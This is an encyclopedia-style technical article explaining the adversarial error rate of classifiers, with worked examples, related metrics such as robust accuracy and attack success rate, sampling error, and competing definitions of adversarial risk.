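# The adversarial error rate of classifiers under evasion attacks

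## Classifiers, test error and evasion attacks

The adversarial error rate of a classifier is the fraction of labelled test inputs that the classifier gets wrong after an attacker has changed each input within a fixed limit. It is the ordinary test error measured on the altered inputs. Machine learning researchers use it to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps giving correct labels under attack. It appears in work on image recognition, malware detection and, more recently, classifiers that run on quantum computers.

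### Classifiers and clean error

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where the input x is a vector of m numbers and the label is one of k classes. For a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, m is 784 (one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a 28 by 28 grid) and k is 10. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels per image with three colour values each, so m is 3,072. Other kinds of input can also be represented as numbers. For example, a malware detector may take a list of counts that describe a file and return "malicious" or "clean".

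Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. The points where two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary, a surface that divides the space of possible inputs into regions with one label each. Altering an input changes its label when the change moves it across this boundary.

In supervised learning, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of the function until its outputs fit the known labels of many training inputs. The developer keeps a separate batch of labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), out of training as the test set. Clean error is the fraction of test examples for which f(xᵢ) differs from yᵢ. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a separate neural network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Their ship-or-truck network labelled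 95.80% of its 2,000 test images correctly, so it made 84 mistakes and had a clean error of 4.2%.

The same 4.2% is also an estimate of a probability. Suppose the test examples, each an input with its label, are independent draws from a distribution D. The classifier then has a fixed probability p of mislabeling a new draw from D, and the observed fraction of mistakes estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 84 mistakes in 2,000, the standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, so p probably lies between 3.3% and 5.1%. The estimate holds for future inputs only if they also come from D, and someone who tampers with the inputs breaks that condition, however large the test set was.

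### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at test time, after training, to make the classifier get it wrong. The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, by adding a faint pattern to one photograph. The pattern moved each colour value by 0.007, which on the network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the result, in which the network labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", although a viewer would not notice the change.

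Malicious PDF files are a well-studied case outside images, partly because, as *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out, the structure of a PDF lets an attacker make very fine modifications. *PDF-Malware* (2021) describes a simple attack on a neural-network detector. The infected files in the training data mostly held just the malicious payload, whereas ordinary documents contain many objects such as pages and fonts. The attack therefore adds empty objects to an infected file until its object counts resemble those of an ordinary document. This rarely affects how the file behaves, because PDF readers can usually still find the original objects, whereas deleting objects tends to break the file. More than 98% of the altered files got past the detector. Unlike an image attacker, who has to keep the picture looking the same, a malware attacker can change the features the classifier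 uses a great deal, as long as the program still works.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion from data poisoning, in which the attacker changes the classifier by altering its training data.

### The loss and its gradient

The padding attack needed only a guess about what the detector relied on. Attackers can rarely make such a guess for images. They also can't tell from the label which way to change an input, because the label stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. They therefore use the training loss, which changes more smoothly with the input and which developers already need to train the classifier.

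A loss function J(θ, x, y) takes the classifier's parameters θ, an input x and a label y, and returns a number that is small when the classifier scores y well above the other labels and large when it scores another label well above y. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to y. This loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over a fixed set of inputs, whereas an attacker leaves θ unchanged and adjusts x to raise the loss on the correct label.

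The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, is the list of m numbers that tells the attacker how to do this. Its j-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the j-th pixel gets brighter. For a small change η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Brightening the pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative entries raises the loss, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains the gradient in this way, as an instruction for each pixel. The computation is cheap. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, yields all m entries in a single backward pass through the network. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t puts t in the place of y and moves x so as to lower the loss instead.

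The approximation is good only close to x. To go further, the attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point and step again.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use a simple linear classifier to explain how changes too small to see can have a large effect. The classifier computes a weighted sum w · x of the pixel values and compares it with a threshold, so a change η to the image shifts the sum by w · η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each pixel contributes 0.001 and the total shift is 0.784. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

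Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a clean error of 1.6%. They moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction set by the sign of the gradient, and the classifier got 99% of the images wrong. This is the worst possible change of that size for a linear classifier, and although it only approximates the worst change for a deep network, it is often enough to change the label.

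### White-box and black-box access

An attacker needs the parameters θ to compute ∇ₓJ exactly. A white-box attacker knows the parameters, the architecture and, in NIST's definition, the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the classifier's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has intermediate knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

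Withholding a classifier's parameters slows an attack but does not rule it out. If the classifier returns confidence scores, the attacker can change the input slightly, query again and estimate the gradient from the difference in scores. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input that already has the wrong label and move it along the decision boundary towards the original input. NIST reports that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also avoid these queries by training a substitute classifier, computing gradients on it and submitting the resulting inputs to the target. This often works because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, many images altered to fool one network also fool networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

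Researchers who measure robustness mostly assume white-box access because they think a test should cover the worst attacker. Real attackers can use much cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which investigators examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients.

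### Why clean error does not reveal the weakness

Clean error is an average over naturally occurring inputs, but an attacker chooses the input. The altered panda photograph is a valid input, but no camera would produce that exact pattern of tiny shifts, so a test set will almost certainly not contain it or anything like it. A classifier could therefore mislabel every such input without increasing its clean error.

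Two classifiers with nearly the same error on clean images can behave quite differently a short distance away from the data. *PixelDefend* (2017) demonstrates this with a deliberately contrived classifier, built from a network that labels 92.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 87.3% after random changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. A second model estimates how probable each image is as a natural photograph. The new classifier uses the network's label for images above a certain probability and a random label for the rest. Only 175 of the 10,000 test images get a random label, so accuracy on clean images falls only slightly, to about 90.6%. But 9,874 of the randomly altered images get one, and accuracy on them falls to about 11%.

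Nobody would build that classifier on purpose, and the unmodified network held up fairly well under noise. But adding random noise to test images and counting the errors again can badly mislead a tester, as the experiments of Sutton and colleagues show. For each correctly labelled image, they computed the gradient of the loss, moved the image along that one direction, and recorded the shortest of 256 move lengths that changed the label. They measured length as the square root of the summed squared changes. Across nine of their two-class CIFAR-10 problems, the median share of correctly labelled test images whose label changed was 89.96%. The moves were short, with an average length between 0.35 and 1.47 depending on the pair of classes. A move of length 1, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

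They then made 2,000 random changes to each image on which the attack had worked, limiting their length to a multiple of the length of the successful attack on that image. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if at least one of the 2,000 changed its label. In the median case, 0.17% of the images were vulnerable to noise up to twice as long as the attack, 2.57% at up to five times and 40.57% at up to ten times. For ResNet50, a standard network trained on the much larger photographs of ImageNet, the gradient attack worked on 94.2% of images, and noise up to ten times as long changed the label of 2.5% of those.

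The weighted sum from earlier accounts for most of this gap. If each of the 784 pixels again moves by 0.01, but a coin toss decides whether it moves up or down, the contributions largely cancel. Their total is typically 0.1 × 0.01 × √784, or 0.028, which is 28 times smaller than the 0.784 produced by the chosen signs, and half of the time it pushes the sum in the harmless direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of classifiers*. For inputs with m dimensions, noise in a random direction must, with high probability, be roughly √m times as large as the smallest change that alters the label before it has the same effect. This holds for linear classifiers and for those whose decision boundary curves only gently. For CIFAR-10 images, √m is about 55. The paper also shows that an attacker who may search only within a randomly chosen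 1% of the dimensions can still succeed with a change about ten times the minimum.

Sutton and colleagues give a sharper bound for a flat boundary at distance ε from the input. The probability that a random point within distance δ lies on the far side is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(m/2). With m = 3,072 and δ ten times ε, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should flip at most about 0.02% of images. In the experiment, 40.57% flipped. This is probably partly because the attack searched along a single line, so the length it found is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half as long, the bound would rise to about one draw in a hundred. Real boundaries are also curved, whereas the bound assumes a flat one. The theory explains why random noise is a weak test, but it doesn't reliably predict the exact percentages.

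Training on randomly perturbed images did little to protect MNIST classifiers from a gradient attack. With pixels moved by up to 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% for a network with ordinary training, and 86.2% and 90.4% for two networks trained on randomly perturbed images. A somewhat larger network trained on images altered by the gradient attack itself had an error rate of 17.9%.

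## The definition and a worked example

Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates under attack by counting the altered test images that a classifier mislabeled. Li, Alpcan and colleagues (2024) give a general formula for this kind of count in *Computable Model-Independent Bounds for Adversarial Quantum Machine Learning*. They wrote it for classifiers that run on quantum computers, but it applies to any classifier.

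### The formula

The adversarial error rate of a classifier f under an attack A of strength ε is

AdvErr(ε, A, f) = #{(xᵢ, yᵢ) ∈ Ω : f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / #Ω,

where xᵢ′ = A(f, xᵢ, ε) and ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ < ε.

Ω is the test set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and # means "the number of". The attack method A takes the classifier, one input and the attack strength, and returns the altered input xᵢ′. The double bars stand for the chosen measure of distance, so the last condition keeps the altered input within ε of the original. The numerator counts the pairs for which the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from the original label, though other definitions use a different label here. The denominator counts all pairs, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack.

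The notation A(f, x, ε) leaves out the correct label y, although a typical gradient attack needs y to compute the loss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) includes y among the attack's inputs.

Authors also differ on whether the altered input may lie at a distance of exactly ε. Li and colleagues exclude this, but Croce and Hein (2020) allow it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The difference is usually negligible, but it can matter when inputs change in fixed steps. If an image's brightness values change in steps of 1/255, a strict limit of 8/255 permits seven steps and an inclusive limit permits eight. The example below uses the inclusive limit.

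### Ten points on a line

The example classifier takes a single number x and outputs 1 when x is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The test set has ten inputs, five from each class, and the distance between two inputs is their absolute difference. The table shows which inputs the classifier misclassifies without an attack and under four attacks.

| Input x | Correct label | No attack | Best attack, ε = 0.1 | Shift right by 0.28 | Shift left by 0.28 | Best attack, ε = 0.28 |
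|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | | wrong | | wrong | wrong |
| 0.3 | 1 | | | | | |
| 0.6 | 1 | | | | | |
| 0.9 | 1 | | | | | |
| −0.2 | 1 | wrong | wrong | | wrong | wrong |
| −0.08 | 0 | | wrong | wrong | | wrong |
| −0.25 | 0 | | | wrong | | wrong |
| −0.5 | 0 | | | | | |
| −0.7 | 0 | | | | | |
| −1.0 | 0 | | | | | |
| **Errors** | | **1/10** | **3/10** | **2/10** | **2/10** | **4/10** |

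Without an attack, the classifier gets only the input at −0.2 wrong, so its clean error is 1/10. With ε = 0.1, the best attack moves two inputs across the decision boundary at 0, one from 0.05 to −0.05 and the other from −0.08 to 0.02. The other correctly labelled inputs lie more than 0.1 from the boundary and stay correct. The attack leaves the input at −0.2 where it is, because the classifier already gets it wrong. The two new errors and the original one make the adversarial error rate 3/10.

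The adversarial error rate depends on the classifier, the attack, the attack strength ε and the test set. Raising ε to 0.28 increases the error rate under the best attack to 4/10. At ε = 0.1, an attack that shifts every input to the right by 0.1 gives only 2/10, because it pushes the input at 0.05 away from the boundary. If the test set didn't include the inputs at 0.05 and −0.08, the best attack at ε = 0.1 would give 1/8. A different classifier, which outputs 1 when x is above −0.14, has a clean error of 2/10, up from 1/10, but its adversarial error at ε = 0.1 is also 2/10, down from 3/10. Someone who reads only "an adversarial error rate of 30%" cannot tell which of these factors is responsible for it.

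The same problem arises with real classifiers. One of the simulated quantum classifiers that Li and colleagues tested had a clean error of 7.7%. Its adversarial error was 14.0% under one attack and 56.4% under another, but the strengths of the two attacks were measured with different distance metrics. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that researchers test their attacks on different models and datasets and with incompatible criteria. Some report the success rate at a fixed strength and others the median size of the change, so readers often can't compare two attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and to report the clean accuracy and the settings of every attack, especially its number of steps.

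### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error rate, which is 7/10 in the example at ε = 0.1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main metric for robustness. *Quantum Neural Networks Under Depolarization Noise* (Winderl, Franco and Lorenz, 2023) calls the same quantity "adversarial accuracy", and its formula is the exact complement of Li and colleagues' formula.

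*RobustBlack* (2024) defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the fraction of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. A failed attack doesn't prove that an input meets this standard, because the attack may have missed a change that works. The two definitions give the same result in the ten-point example, because anyone can check the whole permitted range by hand.

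Attack success rate is usually the fraction of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors, so it has a smaller denominator than the adversarial error rate. The classifier gets nine of the ten inputs right before the attack, and the best attack at ε = 0.1 turns two of these into errors, so the rate is 2/9, or about 22%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which compared 15 attacks on 16 models, uses this definition, as does *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023). Sutton and colleagues also reported success rates of this kind for their gradient attack.

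Let c be the clean error, s the attack success rate among initially correct inputs and a the adversarial error rate. If every input that was wrong before the attack still counts as wrong afterwards, the errors consist of the original mistakes plus a fraction s of the remaining inputs:

a = c + (1 − c)s.

Solving for s gives

s = (a − c)/(1 − c),

and robust accuracy is

1 − a = (1 − c)(1 − s).

The last equation appears in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For the ten points, the equation gives 9/10 × 7/9 = 7/10.

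The adversarial error rate exceeds the attack success rate s by c(1 − s), where c is the clean error. This gap is small when the classifier is accurate or the attack is very successful, and it is zero when the clean error is zero. It is largest when the classifier is inaccurate and the attack is weak.

The choice between adversarial error rate and attack success rate can change which classifier looks better. Suppose classifier P has a clean error of 2% and an attack succeeds on 30% of its initially correct inputs, while classifier Q has a clean error of 20% and an attack success rate of 20%. Q has the lower attack success rate, but P has the lower adversarial error rate, at 31.4% against 36%. *RobustBlack* uses attack success rate because robust accuracy mixes a model's ordinary mistakes with its weakness under attack. This makes sense for a study of attacks, but it can mislead as a measure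 of a classifier, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has an attack success rate of zero. On the ten points, a classifier that always answers 1 gets this perfect score while misclassifying half of the inputs. Reporting clean error alongside attack success rate reveals the problem and lets readers calculate the adversarial error rate.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successfully altered images by the number of all samples, rather than by the number of initially correct inputs, and presents the result as robust accuracy seen from the attacker's side. If the two effective changes in the example were the only successes, the rate would be 2/10 instead of 2/9. If the input that was already wrong also counted as a success, it would be 3/10. The paper also proposes a rate that counts only the successes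 a detector misses. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40% of all images and the detector misses a quarter of those, this rate is 10%. A reader who wants to convert a published attack success rate therefore has to check both the denominator and what counted as a success.

### Inputs that are already wrong

The shift to the right by 0.28 shows a weakness in a literal reading of the formula. It moves the inputs at −0.08 and −0.25 across the boundary, so the classifier gets them wrong, but it also moves the input at −0.2 to 0.08, so the classifier correctly labels an input it had previously misclassified. This shift scores 2/10, while the best attack of the same strength scores 4/10.

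A repair can make a stronger attack look weaker. Shifting every input to the right by 0.1 gives errors at −0.2 and −0.08, a rate of 2/10. Shifting by 0.22 repairs the input at −0.2 but is too small to move the one at −0.25 across the boundary, so the rate falls to 1/10. This equals the clean error, even though the attack still causes the error at −0.08.

Real attacks can repair mistakes in a less artificial way. Some push an input away from the classifier's current label without using the correct label. This is the same as pushing it away from the correct label when the classifier is right, but when the classifier is wrong, the attack may push the input into the correct label. With ε = 0.28, an attack that flips the classifier's answer wherever it can would change four of the ten answers, but one of these changes is the repair at −0.2, so the attack would score 3/10.

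Evaluators avoid the problem by counting every input misclassified before the attack as an error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for instance, attack only the initially correct inputs, and only these can count towards accuracy after the attack. The rule also saves computing time. It is justified because the attacker may move an input by any distance up to ε, including zero, and so can leave an existing error unchanged.

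Scionis and colleagues reach the same result by assigning each input a minimal adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Their ideal robust accuracy at strength ε is the fraction of inputs whose distance is greater than ε. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero, so it never counts towards robust accuracy, and robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy.

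With this rule, no attack can score below the clean error. The shift to the right by 0.28 scores 3/10, which is still lower than the best attack's 4/10 because a shift to the right cannot make the classifier misclassify the input at 0.05.

### Combining attacks input by input

When the inputs are shifted left by 0.28, the classifier does get the input at 0.05 wrong, along with the one at −0.2, so the error rate is again 2/10. An evaluator who ran both shifts and reported the higher rate would report 2/10. But an attacker can choose a direction for each input separately, which produces errors at 0.05, −0.2, −0.08 and −0.25 and so reaches the best attack's rate of 4/10.

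The correct order is therefore to ask, for each input, whether any of the attacks makes the classifier wrong, and only then to average over the inputs:

combined rate = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ eᵢⱼ.

Here n is the number of inputs, and eᵢⱼ is 1 if attack j makes the classifier wrong on input i and 0 otherwise. Averaging over inputs before taking the maximum over attacks gives the error rate of the single most successful attack, which is never higher than the combined rate.

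Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the input-by-input method attack bundling. He shows how large the difference can be with an example of n inputs and n attacks, where each attack fools the classifier on exactly one input, and a different one each time. The best single attack then has an error rate of only 1/n, while bundling gives 100%. With n = 1,000, the usual summary would be 0.1% for a classifier that fails on every input.

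Carlini and colleagues also recommend the input-by-input rate, but they observe that the strongest single attack often produces a rate very close to it. This is plausible when the attacks are similar and one of them is better than the rest. Combining attacks helps most when they fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test, therefore combines four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and counts an input as an error if any of them succeeds.

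Combining attacks in this way assumes that the attacker can try several altered inputs and see which one works. Goodfellow points out that some real attackers cannot, because a service may ban an account that appears to be trying out attacks, or the attacker may learn the input too late to run more than one attack. The combined rate is too pessimistic for these attackers. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier can test all the altered inputs privately and submit only the one that worked.

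Classifiers that use random numbers need more care, because f(x′) can differ from one run to the next. Suppose such a classifier gives a wrong answer on 10% of its runs, whichever altered input it receives. An evaluator who tries 20 altered inputs once each has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one error. If the attacker submits the input that caused the error again, it still works only 10% of the time. Goodfellow suggests running the classifier several times on each altered input and choosing the input with the best average result.

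### The true adversarial error

The best attack's rate on a test set is an estimate of a probability, just as clean error is. Let (x, y) be a random input and its label from a distribution D. The true adversarial error at strength ε is

P[there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y].

This expression does not include an attack method, so an input counts if a permitted change with the required effect exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Li and colleagues write the same probability with their strict limit on distance, for the case in which a fixed rule gives every input one correct label.

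Uesato and colleagues start from a more general quantity, the expected value of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the permitted region. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the largest loss is 1 when a harmful change exists and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore the probability that a harmful change exists. This is the true adversarial error, except that they restrict the region to inputs that can occur under D.

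Suppose the ten points are a sample from a distribution in which x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The correct label is normally 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the others, but each input has a 10% chance of having the opposite label. The classifier's clean error is then 10%. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input within 0.1 of the boundary, which is 10% of inputs. The classifier is already wrong on a tenth of the remaining 90%, so the true adversarial error is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

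The measured rate was 30%. The attack was the best one possible, but the sample of ten happened to contain two correctly labelled inputs close to the boundary, when about one would be expected.

### Sampling error

If the test inputs are independent draws from D and the attack is the best possible on each of them, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The measured rate then equals the true adversarial error p on average, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), as for clean error. With p = 19% and ten inputs, the standard error is 12.4 percentage points, so a measured rate of 30% is less than one standard error above p.

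At an adversarial error rate of 30%, the standard error is about 0.5 points for 10,000 inputs, 1.4 points for 1,000 and 8.4 points for 30. With 30 inputs, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 13% to 47%. The evaluator needs four times as many inputs to halve the standard error.

Measuring clean error takes one pass through the classifier per input, but an attack can take thousands. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 forward and backward passes for AutoAttack. Evaluators therefore often attack fewer inputs than they use to measure clean error. Li and colleagues used 10,000 inputs for clean error during training and 2,500, or 250 per class, for adversarial error. They state that the standard deviation of the adversarial rate is below 4 percentage points, which is cautious, since the binomial formula gives at most 1 point for 2,500 inputs and about 3.2 points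 for a single class of 250. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation examples for each model, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points at a rate of 30%. One dataset that Winderl and colleagues used, of iris flower measurements, had only 40 test inputs, which would give a standard error of 7.2 points at the same rate.

The formula is unreliable when the observed error rate is near 0 or 1. If an attack finds no errors among 30 inputs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the estimate were exact, even though a classifier with a true error rate of 9.5% would make no errors on 30 inputs about one time in twenty.

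A larger test set reduces only the error that comes from the choice of inputs. If the attack misses harmful changes, the measured rate is too low on average, however many inputs the evaluator adds. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary test loss, which has no such bias.

Testing two classifiers on the same inputs allows a more precise comparison than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose their adversarial error rates on 1,000 inputs are 30% and 28%. If the evaluator had used a separate sample for each classifier, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. But suppose both were tested on the same inputs, and the attack caused an error by only the first classifier on 40 inputs and by only the second on 20. Both classifiers were right or both were wrong on the other 940, so those inputs don't help show which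 is better, and the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.8 points. The gap is then about two and a half standard errors. Evaluators can make this comparison only if they keep each classifier's result for every input, not just the two rates.

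## Which label counts as correct after the change

The adversarial error rate compares the classifier's answer on an altered input with the label of the original. This comparison is valid as long as the change doesn't affect which label is correct. A viewer still sees a panda in the altered panda photograph, so "panda" remains the right answer. But an attacker allowed to make large enough changes could turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. The tester would then count the right answer, "5", as an error and the wrong answer, "3", as correct.

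### Three definitions

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in use, each of which compares the prediction on the altered input x′ with a different label. Let y(x) be the correct label of the original input x, and y(x′) the correct label of x′.

| Definition | Risk at strength ε |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | P[there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)] |
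| Corrupted instance | P[there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y(x)] |
| Error region | P[there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y(x′)] |

The adversarial error rate uses the corrupted-instance definition, whose risk is the true adversarial error defined earlier. Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) that prediction change is common in studies of single inputs. It is poorly suited to evaluating a whole classifier because it ignores whether the original prediction was correct. Like the attack success rate, the prediction-change risk is zero for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

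Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, because only there is every successful x′ certain to be an input that the classifier gets wrong.

The corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal if no permitted change alters the correct label. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are equal if the classifier is right on every original input. If both conditions hold, all three risks are equal. Testers can meet the second condition by attacking only the inputs the classifier gets right. The first depends on the task and on ε, so a more accurate classifier does not help meet it.

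### Ten bits, counted by hand

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on conjunctions, which are rules that answer 1 only if certain bits are all 1. In a small case of their problem, each input is ten random bits, so all 1,024 possible inputs are equally likely. The correct label is 1 if the first two bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The classifier instead answers 1 only if all ten bits are 1. The attacker may flip three bits.

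Under prediction change, the input with ten 1s counts toward the error rate, because flipping any bit changes the answer from 1 to 0. For the other 1,023 inputs, the attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1. Three flips are enough if the input has one, two or three 0s, and there are 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 such inputs. The total is 176 out of 1,024, or 17.2%.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, the 256 inputs that begin with two 1s have the correct label 1. The classifier already outputs 0 on 255 of them, and one flip makes it output 0 on the last, so all 256 count as errors. The other 768 inputs have the correct label 0, so the attacker must make the classifier output 1, which again requires reaching ten 1s. Of the 175 inputs within reach, 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 have all their 0s among the last eight bits, so they begin with two 1s and are already counted. The remaining 83 bring the total to 339,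 or 33.1%.

Under the error-region definition, the attacker needs an x′ that begins with two 1s and has a 0 among its last eight bits. Setting the first two bits to 1 takes at most two flips. If the last eight bits are all 1s, a third flip changes one of them to 0. This works from every starting point, so the risk is 100%.

| Flips allowed | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
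|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 100% |

The 83 inputs that the attacker adds under the corrupted-instance definition count as errors even though the classifier labels x′ correctly. In each case, x′ is the input with ten 1s, whose correct label is 1, and the classifier outputs 1. The prediction-change total includes the same 83 inputs, plus the 92 on which the attack corrects a mistake. The error-region total includes all 768 inputs with the correct label 0, because the attacker changes the correct label to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0.

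Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter rule, under which f(x′) must differ from both y(x) and y(x′). With two classes, the attacker must therefore cause an error without changing the correct label. Only the 256 inputs that begin with two 1s qualify, and the classifier was already wrong on 255 of them, so the attack adds only one error under this rule.

A standard learning algorithm can produce a classifier of this kind. It starts by requiring every bit and drops a requirement whenever a training example with the label 1 lacks that bit. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on inputs of 100 bits with 7,232 training examples. If the true rule required 20 or more bits, examples with the label 1 were so rare (about one in a million for 20 bits) that the algorithm almost always kept all 100 requirements. The clean error was below 0.01%. The attacker needed an average of about 50 flips under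 prediction change and corrupted instance. Under the error-region definition, the average was about half the number of bits in the true rule, so about 10 for a rule of 20 bits. With a second algorithm, limited to short rules, the attacker needed nearly the same number of flips under all three definitions once the true rule had 20 or more bits. How much the choice of definition matters depends on the classifier as well as on the task.

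### A perfect classifier can score 100%

Suppose the classifier in the ten-bit example is the true rule. It labels every input correctly, altered or not, so its clean error and error-region risk are both zero. But two flips are always enough to change the correct label, and the classifier's answer changes with it. The tester compares that answer with the old label, so the adversarial error rate is 100%.

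A classifier that answers 0 to everything has a clean error of 25% and an adversarial error rate of 25% at any attack strength. With three flips, this classifier has the lowest adversarial error rate, the one with eight unnecessary requirements has the second lowest, and the perfect one has the highest. Ranking them by clean error reverses this order.

The earlier example of points on a line has a milder form of the same flaw. When the attacker pushes an input across zero, the classifier gives the label that is usually correct at the new position.

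Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state the problem in general terms in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let ε be the size of the largest permitted change, and let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label. If ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every input, every permitted change preserves the correct label, as the premise requires. If ε is larger than ε*(x) for some input x, a permitted change can give x a different correct label. A classifier that labels x correctly and keeps its answer after that change is wrong on the changed input, while one that changes its answer has an adversarial error at x.

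A very small ε avoids the clash, but it also excludes large changes that nobody would notice. Finding a distance that separates harmless changes from the others is also hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, it would already solve the classification task, because anyone could give a new input the label of its nearest labelled example.

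### Is accuracy in conflict with robustness?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Diochnos and colleagues cite this result and say that it concerns the corrupted-instance definition. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) gives a toy example of such a conflict from earlier work.

Each input belongs to class + or class −, and the two are equally common. One feature, which the attacker cannot change, matches the class, say, 90% of the time. There are also many weak features. Each is a poor predictor of the class on its own, but their average matches it 99% of the time. The attacker can shift the weak features slightly, so that those of a + input are distributed exactly like those of a − input, and vice versa. A classifier that uses only the fixed feature is 90% accurate with or without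 the attack. If a classifier uses only the average, the attack reduces its accuracy from 99% to 1%.

Combining the features does not help. Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 1%, and the fixed feature and the weak ones are independent within each class. After the attack, a + input whose fixed feature is right looks exactly like a natural − input whose fixed feature is wrong. Inputs whose fixed feature is wrong make up 10% of the natural data. Since the classifier errs on only 1% of the data, it gets at most a tenth of these inputs wrong and gives the rest the label of their weak features. In general, if the fixed feature is right with probability p above one half and the clean error is δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), which is 9% here.

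The argument works because the attacked + inputs are indistinguishable from natural inputs that are usually −. The accurate classifier therefore labels them −, and the tester marks this wrong because they started as +. Liu therefore lists this example among the "relevant" perturbations, which are those that change the true class.

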